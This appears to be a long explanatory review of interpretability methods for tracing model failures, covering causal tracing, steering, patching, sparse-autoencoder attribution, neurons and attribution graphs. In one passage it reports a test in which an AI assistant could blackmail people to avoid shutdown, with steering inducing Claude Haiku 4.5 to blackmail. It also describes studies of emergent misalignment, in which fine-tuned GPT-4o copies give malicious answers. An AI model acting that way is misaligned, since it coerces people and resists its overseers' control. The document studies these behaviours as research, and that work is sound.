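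One weakness of this test is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

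Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. An edit in one layer can override what the model gathers in others, so a successful repair does not show where the error began, just as it doesn't in a replay where the diagnoser pays the right refund at the end. The facts were short and simple, and both models are small by current standards, so these figures may not carry over to long chains of reasoning in larger models.

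### One wrong sign in a long calculation

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, November 2026) used real failures to test the link between locating a fault and controlling it. It examined solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. It wrote a minus in front of the third term where the rule requires a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

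The researchers studied five models from different families on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. The models attempted 18,145 problems, and language-model judges, with human review of unclear cases, identified 1,528 answers in which only a sign was wrong. The researchers added 1,725 correct solutions for comparison. They used a discovery set of 1,000 cases to choose which layers to change, how to change them and the thresholds for success, and kept the other 2,253 to test those choices.

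For each case, they fed the model its own solution up to the token before the sign. They then multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the network's final matrix, as if that layer were the last, and calculated how much higher the written sign's logit was than the other sign's. Depending on the model, this gap peaked in the last quarter of the network in 72–97% of errors on determinants and 70–100% of errors on integration by parts. A few late MLP layers contributed most of the gap in every model except Phi-4, where the contributions were more evenly spread.

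To test whether these layers controlled the sign, they changed the outputs of two of them:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*·*u*)*u*

Here *h* is the layer's output and *u* is a unit vector along which the minus token's logit rises and the plus token's falls. Setting *α* to 1 removes the output's component along *u*, and setting it to 3 pushes the model towards plus. The table gives the held-out results at *α* = 3 for cases where the model had written a minus.

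| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late | Errors flipped, determinants | Errors flipped, integration | Correct minus signs broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 54% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 93% | 97% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 70% | 59% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The same intervention at similar depths flipped between 4% and 93% of errors, though the 93% is 13 of only 14 cases. The model whose errors most consistently peaked late was the hardest to change. The effect depended on the direction, since a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases across the discovery and held-out sets. On determinants, 9 of Llama's 42 flips were not repairs, because they changed a sign that was already right.

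The last column shows a more serious problem for anyone looking for a fault. The intervention flipped correct minus signs about as readily as wrong ones, and in Llama it flipped nearly all the correct ones on determinants. It made the model less likely to write any minus sign, correct or not. The same late layers write both right and wrong signs, so they may be like the calculator in the refund pipeline, which returned the wrong sum because it had received the wrong ruling.

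Agarwal and colleagues argue that the error did not start earlier, because an inherited error would have shown up in the middle layers, where they found no clear lead for either sign. But their readout detects only information that already favours one of the two tokens. If the model miscounted the terms in an early layer and stored the result in some other form, the readout could miss it.

They also tried patching, replacing a late layer's output in a failed run with its average over correct runs. In Llama's layer 79, this fixed 27 of 189 errors, but mainly because the correct runs contained a different mix of plus and minus signs. When the researchers averaged only over correct runs with the same written sign, the patch fixed 8 errors and on average strengthened the wrong sign. Averaging over many problems loses whatever is specific to one of them, so this failure does not prove that the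 late layers contain nothing specific to the error.

The researchers fixed up to six predictions for each model before scoring the held-out cases. Of the 29 predictions scored, 23 came true, 5 were near misses and 1 failed. The successful predictions included Phi-4's resistance to the intervention, but the researchers had already tried the intervention on the discovery cases and set the thresholds from them. They could predict which model would resist because of those tests, and would have predicted the opposite from the location alone.

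### Why Phi-4 resists

On determinants, Phi-4's wrong signs led the right ones by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes the wrong sign about 54 million times as likely as the right one. The medians for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were between about 5.5 and 7.5. On integration by parts, most of Phi-4's leads were at least 28 logits.

In Phi-4, the intervention reduced the lead on the held-out determinant errors by 9.0 logits on average, more than in any other model, but flipped only 4% of them. In Mistral, it reduced the lead by 1.0 logit and flipped 34%. Phi-4 therefore ranks as the easiest of the five models to influence on this task by change in logits, but the hardest by share of answers changed.

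Phi-4 also spreads the computation over more layers. On determinants, fifteen MLP layers contributed to the wrong sign, and the two that the researchers targeted supplied only 19% of the MLP layers' total contribution to it. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. In another test, removing the sign component from the five layers they had identified lowered it by 0.19, while doing the same to five random layers lowered it by 2.70. Ranking Phi-4's layers by contribution was therefore a poor guide to which ones matter when removed.

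A much stronger intervention can overcome the lead. With *α* at 12, changing one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors. Even when the researchers calculated a separate strength for each case from its earlier responses, they flipped only 5 of 10. A developer would rarely have those responses in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that what a layer does predicts whether the intervention will work. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 push towards minus regardless of which sign the model then writes, while in Llama, layer 79 strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. They expect the intervention to work better on layers like Qwen's than on layers like Llama's. Their results do not fit this well, because Llama had the highest flip rate on integration by parts. Phi-4's results are better explained by how far ahead the leading sign is and how many layers contribute to that lead, both of which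 an investigator can measure before trying to steer the model.

### Backup parts and self-repair

When one part of a network is removed, other parts can also change their behavior. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model at a time and found that another layer compensated. They also found late MLP layers that suppress the most likely token, so an investigator who weakens that token may also weaken its suppression. These effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

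Suppose head A adds 3 to the lead of "90" over "45". A later head, B, adds nothing while A works but adds 2.5 when A's output is missing. Removing only A lowers the lead by 0.5, and removing only B does not change it. Removing both lowers it by 3, so testing one head at a time misses most of the effect.

The sign-error study contains some evidence of this, though less than it may seem. Agarwal and colleagues report that removing the sign component from five layers at once had a much larger effect than removing it from any one. In Llama, on integration by parts, removing it from all five lowered the lead by 7.09 logits, compared with 3.46 for the strongest single layer. But the second-strongest layer lowered it by 2.62 on its own, so simple addition explains most of the joint effect. Qwen's results on determinants are better evidence. Its strongest layer lowered the lead by 0.46 and none of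 the others by more than 0.42, so the five separate effects add up to at most 2.14. Removing the component from all five together lowered the lead by 2.52, which suggests that the layers partly compensate for one another.

If several parts can each sustain a failure on their own, the fault is the whole set, as in the refund case, where the policy was old and the delivery date was wrong. Such sets are much harder to find inside a network than in a trace, because a model with 5,120 attention heads has 13.1 million pairs of heads, before counting MLP layers or tokens. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling one layer usually affected only a few later layers, which helps somewhat with the search.

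### Two attempts to trace misleading text

Despite these difficulties, patching can sometimes narrow a failure to a small set of parts. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied medical models that answer questions about images. Sometimes a misleading sentence overrides what the image shows. For example, a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, but the model answers that there is none because the accompanying text says the patient has no cough.

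They began by running the model with and without the misleading text and patching one layer at a time. Their score for a layer was how much closer the patch brought the model to its original preference, which is the recovery score before dividing by the total gap. In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, the scores were highest in layers 12 to 17. They then removed individual heads in the most promising layers, and kept those whose removal weakened the influence of the misleading text without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. This left six heads, fewer than 1% of the total. The table shows how often the model followed the misleading text on one set of radiology questions:

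| Position of the misleading text | Original model | Random heads removed | Located heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.6% | 15.4% |
| Before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |

With the text before the question, removing the six heads turned only 0.5% of answers from right to wrong. Choosing six heads solely for their effect on the failure would have lowered the failure rate further, to 6.7%, but would have turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong. The method also found a separate group of heads, in later layers, that led models to name a diagnosis when the researchers had masked the relevant part of the image. Hulu-Med 4B originally answered that it did not know in 37.9% of these cases. Removing this second group of heads raised that share to 65.2%, while removing random heads raised it to 45.5%.

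This satisfies several of the tests of a good localization, since the change removes many of the failures, does little damage elsewhere and works better than a random choice. But when the misleading text comes just before the answer, the model still followed it 70% of the time, which leaves much of the failure unexplained. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in this case the text influences the answer by a shorter route that bypasses the heads they found. They also assume that the remaining heads do not compensate when one is missing, which the work on self-repair gives reason to doubt. Their results already include any compensation, because they measured the model's final answers, but their head-by-head search could have missed backup heads.

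In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a similar failure and did not find it. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, 398 multiple-choice questions with a hint falsely claiming that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the endorsed option with it. On a history question about Pope Urban II, for example, it switched from pilgrimages to trade routes when the hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor.

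The researchers ran seven patching tests, copying activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. A site counted as the source of the failure only if patching it restored more of the original preference in cases where the hint had worked than in matched cases where it had not. Only one test, a scan of six layers at each of the last 24 tokens, found such a site. That scan covered 144 sites, so it could have found one by chance. The researchers also patched the selected sites together and, in a separate check, chose sites using some cases and tested them on others. Both times, patching restored less of the preference in the cases where the hint had worked than in the matched cases.

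These results are weaker evidence against a compact source than seven failed tests might suggest, partly because the recovery score divides a patch's effect by the hint's effect. Suppose the hint takes the right option from 4 logits ahead to 2 behind, and a patch puts it 1 ahead. The recovery is 3 / 6 = 0.5. In a case where the hint failed, the lead might fall only from 4 to 3.8, and a patch that brings it back to 4 scores a perfect 1. The second case scores higher, although the patch moved the lead fifteen times as far in the first. Li, Ma and colleagues warn about these differences in the denominator, and about their decision to limit every score to between 0 and 1. They conclude that their methods did not isolate a compact mechanism, and leave open whether one exists.

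The two studies also searched differently. Zhu and colleagues removed heads at every token and checked whether the failure became rarer, while the scan in the hint study replaced one layer's activations at one token at a time. Such a scan could miss a group of heads spread across several layers, such as the six in Hulu-Med. DeepSeek-14B also writes out its reasoning, which may have made the search harder. Once the hint has affected that text, every later token can draw on it, and restoring the activations at one position leaves the rest of the text in place.

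## Attributing a behaviour to sparse-autoencoder features

Patching might lead an investigator to layer 40 of the refund model, but that layer's output at one token is a list of several thousand numbers. She would know roughly where the computation went wrong, but not what the mistake was. In the pipeline, she could learn both the location and the mistake from the checker's log entry, because it had a name and readable contents. Researchers try to make activations interpretable by breaking them into features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "deadline" or "out-of-date document".

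Researchers first looked for meanings in single neurons, the numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two matrices. The AI developer Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as the basic unit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons and reuses each neuron in many combinations. If that is right, an investigator has to find these combinations before she can interpret the network's activity.

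### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It takes in one activation vector *x*, such as the residual stream at one token after layer 40, and computes a strength for each feature:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *x*·*e*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths:

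*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction the SAE reads to detect feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is the direction it adds to rebuild the vector, and *c*ᵢ and *b* are constants. Training adjusts all of these to bring *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most of the strengths at zero, either by penalising their total or by allowing only a fixed number to be above zero. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. The dictionary can be very large (OpenAI's SAE for the middle layer of GPT-4o has 2.1 million features), but only a few features are active at once. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes some related dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2 that use about 10 to 20 features per token.

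A trained SAE returns numbered features without names. To label one, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help, and check which output tokens its direction makes more likely. On the jacket request, they might find that "time limit in days" activates at 4.1 on the token "60", while "out-of-date document" stays at zero throughout last year's policy. This would suggest that the model did not represent the policy as out of date.

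Anthropic extended the method in 2024 from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, but its weaknesses also became apparent in larger models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams' dictionaries for the same model did not match, and that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious passage, or on text with no logical connection to religion. The SAE also rebuilds the original vector only approximately, so the cause of a failure may lie in the part it leaves out.

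### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field gives malicious answers in others. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while a copy trained on subtly wrong health advice gave them 61.5% of the time.

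To find what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token. For ten of these features, adding the direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score to 57%. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

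They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour. Knowing only where in the model the fault was would not have suggested this explanation. The feature also gave an early warning, since its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

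The researchers had put the fault in the training data, and the feature was a step between the data and the behaviour. They could also repair the copy trained on insecure code without intervening on the feature, by training it on secure code for 35 steps, which cut its score from 17.7% to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues describe their setting as relatively easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had the same model from just before a short fine-tuning run. An auditor looking for unknown problems has none of these advantages.

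### Estimating each feature's contribution

A feature can become more active without affecting the behaviour in question, and most faulty models do not come with a healthy copy for comparison. To deal with both problems, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much each feature contributed to a bad answer within a single model. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

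Let *a* be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over a large set of prompts, and *d* a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product *a*·*d* measures how strongly the activation points along *d*. Mean ablation replaces *a*·*d* with its average value, *ā*·*d*, and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If *L* is the log-loss of the bad completion, −log *P*(completion), the effect of this change is

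Δ*L* = *L*(*a* − [(*a* − *ā*)·*d*]*d*) − *L*(*a*).

A positive Δ*L* means the bad completion becomes less likely when the feature returns to its usual level, so the feature had been contributing to it.

Computing this exactly requires a separate run for each of about two million features. The gradient *g*, which lists how fast *L* changes with each number in *a*, provides a shortcut. For a small change *h* in the activations, *L* changes by about *g*·*h*. Mean ablation is the change *h* = −[(*a* − *ā*)·*d*]*d*, so

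Δ*L* ≈ *δ* = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*).

One run forwards through the network and one backwards give *g* at every token, after which each feature needs only a little arithmetic. For example, two features on the jacket request might have these values when the model answers "$90":

| Feature | *a*·*d* | *ā*·*d* | *g*·*d* | *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Full refund" | 5 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| "Free gifts" | 1.1 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 |

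Returning "full refund" to its average would cut the probability of "$90" to about 30% of its current value, since *e*^−1.2 ≈ 0.30. "Free gifts" has a much steeper gradient, so adding a lot of it might make the model overpay almost anyone. But it was barely more active than usual on this request, so it contributed little. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw the same distinction, using the gradient to find the features that could most strongly cause a completion and attribution to find the features that actually caused it.

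Some features make any answer about money more likely, whether right or wrong. To screen these out, the researchers sampled the same model repeatedly on the same prompt, paired a bad completion with a good one, and subtracted the good one's attribution from the bad one's. If *g*·*d* for "full refund" is +0.2 when the answer is "$45", then *δ* for that answer is −0.8, and subtracting it from the 1.2 for "$90" gives 2.0. Ablating the feature should then divide the odds of "$90" against "$45" by about *e*², or 7.4. The researchers averaged these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs, then ranked the features.

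Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical, and the model wrote one answer rather than the other by chance. The score therefore explains why a bad answer was likely, but not why this customer got a bad answer and the next customer didn't. It also covers only the prompt's tokens, so it can miss a feature that first becomes active halfway through a long answer.

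### When the estimate is wrong

The shortcut relies on the gradient staying about the same between *a*·*d* and *ā*·*d*. Suppose a later layer passes the feature's strength *p* through a sigmoid, *σ*(*p*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*p*), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, and that this lowers the loss on "$90" by 3*σ*(*p*). On this request *p* is 6, and its average is 0. Ablating the feature would raise the loss by 3(*σ*(6) − *σ*(0)) = 1.49. But the curve is so flat at 6 that *g*·*d* is only −0.0074, which gives *δ* = 0.0074 × 6 = 0.04. The investigator would therefore dismiss the feature, even though it matters more than "full refund".

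One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. Using the gradients at 1, 3 and 5 changes the estimate here to 1.49, but requires extra runs.

Pairing the completions happens to prevent one version of this error. When Phi-4 got the sign of a determinant wrong, it favoured the wrong sign so strongly that a small change in that sign's lead over the right one hardly affected its probability. Attribution on the wrong sign alone would therefore show almost no effect. The log-loss of the right sign still changes with the lead, however, so subtracting one attribution from the other recovers the change in the lead. Flat stretches inside the network can still cause the error, even with paired completions.

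*do we need sparsity afterall*, a small study that ranked neurons by activation difference times gradient, reports that changing about five neurons could sometimes reverse a model's decision, but that the estimated effects were no longer additive when many neurons changed at once.

### Two failures with the same leading feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and tested them by steering. They subtracted each feature from the faulty model, added it to a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

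For comparison, they also tested the 100 features whose activations differed most between the faulty model and the well-behaved one. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could strengthen or weaken the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is useful evidence that attribution is the better filter. It also needs only the faulty model. But both failures were general tendencies that appeared in many answers, which suits a method that averages over dozens of pairs. It is less clear how well the method would work on one wrong step in one calculation.

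The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing named "provocative", came first on both attribution lists. It was also the strongest of the features they tested at producing either failure in a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its direction promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the passages that activate it most are emotionally charged political commentary.

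They were surprised that two such different failures had the same leading feature. The feature may be a real shared cause. But adding a lot of it makes a model write aggressive, incendiary text, often with violent rhetoric, and a grader would probably mark such text as misaligned whatever caused the original failure. A ranting answer that agrees with the user would also count as undesirable validation. The feature led both rankings before any steering, which is better evidence for a shared cause because attribution depends on how active the feature was when the faulty models were behaving normally.

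### Whether the feature caused the failure

Steering is a causal test, since the researcher changes a feature's activation and observes the result, but it tests only whether the feature *can* change the behaviour. Like overwriting the calculator's sum in the refund pipeline, successful steering does not show where the error began.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) returns to the models trained on bad advice and examines the features whose activation had fallen most. The largest fall was in an "assistant persona" feature associated with clear, practical explanations. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers subtracted them from the original model.

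OpenAI interprets the toxic persona as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. On this reading, the toxic persona is like the retriever that supplied an old policy, and the assistant features are like the checker that should have rejected it. But the steering was strong, adding a vector 0.4 times the typical length of the activations at every token. Steering that strongly towards sober explanation might overwhelm the toxic persona even if the loss of the assistant features played no part in the original failure.

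The toxic persona feature does not explain the whole failure either. When Wang and colleagues added it to the original GPT-4o and asked a broader set of questions, the model recommended illegal acts in 54% of the relevant answers but made no more factual errors than before. The copies fine-tuned on bad advice made factual errors in 61% to 92% of the relevant answers. None of the ten leading features by itself reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour.

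An investigator could get closer to the actual cause by returning to the failed runs and performing the mean ablation, instead of estimating its effect, for the hundred or so features that attribution ranks highest. This keeps each change within the range the model normally produces. It can still miss features that compensate for each other, for the same reason that removing one attention head at a time can.

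### Features that look alike but act differently

Even a good label may not reveal what a feature does. In preliminary results from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that appeared to mean "green". They activated on similar passages, promoted similar output tokens and were in similar layers. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

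The researchers could tell the two features apart by the later features each one influenced. The feature that mattered was connected to features for naming colours, including one that directly promotes the word "green", while the other was connected to features for web colour codes. When the researchers asked for green's code instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from that code to the one for blue.

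They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
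| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the information that researchers normally use to write labels, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than chance. The test used only ten groups of features, all chosen to be difficult, so labels are probably a better guide overall than this result suggests. But an investigator faces similarly close alternatives when several features seem to fit a failure. Even at the best score, the right feature ranked about second out of four on average.

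The same check helped in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refuses to blackmail anyone in this test. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one led the model to blackmail when the researchers added it. This shows that adding the feature can produce blackmail, but not that the feature causes any blackmail a model attempts without steering.

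### Neurons as an alternative

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. He explains most apparent mixtures as neurons that start with one pattern and extend to related ones. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

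An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. He acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

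Neurons have a practical advantage for tracing a failure because they are part of the network itself. An investigator can switch one off without relying on another network's approximate reconstruction. A neuron's output is its activation times a fixed vector, so the investigator can also estimate its contribution with the same kind of calculation as for an SAE feature. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, although neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

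Some of the evidence that neurons are readable comes from predicting when they fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only a description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison passages were random text. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised "expert" blocks raised its loss by only 2.9%, so its output depends mostly on a small share of neurons at any one time.

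A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Most of these neurons probably have nothing to do with any particular failure, because the limit applies to all of a model's predictions rather than to one wrong answer. But an investigator who wanted to rule out every other cause would still have many neurons to check.

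The descriptions can also mislead in the same way as feature labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream, they found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

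They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the earlier evidence that many layers can store the same fact. If the refund model had learned the 60-day limit in training, an investigator might be able to interpret most of the neurons that recall it and still find no single neuron whose correction would make the model give the customer $45.

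## Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the connections between features, from the input tokens to one output token. A ranked list of features or neurons does not show these connections. In the refund model, "60-day limit" and "full refund" might both rank highly, but an investigator would still have to guess whether the first activated the second or each affected the answer separately. The graph is a monolithic model's closest equivalent to a pipeline's execution trace, except that researchers have to infer both the parts and what passes between them.

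### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the standard method in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic. They begin by replacing the network's MLP layers. An SAE is no use for this, because it says nothing about how a layer turns its input into its output. They use a transcoder, which takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output through the same kind of sparsely active features. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

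*ŷ*ₗ = *W*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *W*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *W*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

Here *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer *l*, *a*ₖ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer *k*, and *W*ₖₗ holds the directions those features write to layer *l*. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace, and their errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers swapped them into an 18-layer test model, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to different tokens) and the network's rescaling factors at their values from the original run. They also add an error node at each layer and token, which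 holds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With both corrections, the modified model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

Freezing these parts also makes the links between features linear, so the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source feature, and *w*ₛₜ adds up every direct route from *s* to *t*, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. For "full refund" in the jacket case, they might look like this:

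| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence on "full refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60-day limit" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Returned after 40 days" | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "30-day limit" | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Error node | | | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links, so a program then prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node affects the output along all paths and discards the weakest nodes and links. *Circuit Tracing* reports that pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the features that accounted for 80% of the effect on the final logit, and the links that accounted for 95%.

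Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups, called supernodes, that share a role. Three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one group if all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) propose ways to automate the grouping.

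The finished graph describes a model with substitute parts, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, when Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the Texas features, activated California features instead, and got "Sacramento". Anyone can run similar experiments on open models that have transcoders, using the free library *circuit-tracer*.

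### How much of the computation a graph covers

An investigator can check a feature's label, but error nodes have no labels or inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens along paths that contain no error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

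In the jacket example, the influences on "full refund" add up to 4.6, ignoring signs, and features contribute 3.4 of that (74%). Suppose "$90" gets 80% of its input from "full refund" and 20% from error nodes, and the three earlier features depend only on the input tokens. The replacement score is then 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.59. The completeness score is 0.83, the weighted average of 80% for "$90", 74% for "full refund" and 100% for the earlier features. The replacement score is lower because it multiplies the shares that come from features at each step along a path. If every step drew 90% of its input from features, 59% of the influence would remain after five steps.

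In November 2026, researchers at ByteDance released a transcoder for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts, the best of the four designs compared. The method fixes the total number of active features per token at 360 and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. The middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate, receive the most. More than a third of the influence on an average prompt still passes through error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the model predicted the right token, so the scores provide little evidence of how well a graph covers a failure.

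A high score does not show that the features compute the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders can collapse a long chain of steps into one. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a path through seven successive features for the city, while the cross-layer version attributed everything to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could mislead an investigator who needs to know which layer to repair.

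Two transcoders trained on the same model can also contain different features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then repeated the training from a different random start. About 30% of features had a close match in the second run when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when they had a million. Most of the matched features were near copies of single neurons, and in 13 open transcoders such copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activity in the later layers. The remaining features often had interpretable meanings but matched the MLP's own computation poorly. Two graphs of the same failure could therefore contain different features, although they might still agree once an investigator grouped the features by meaning.

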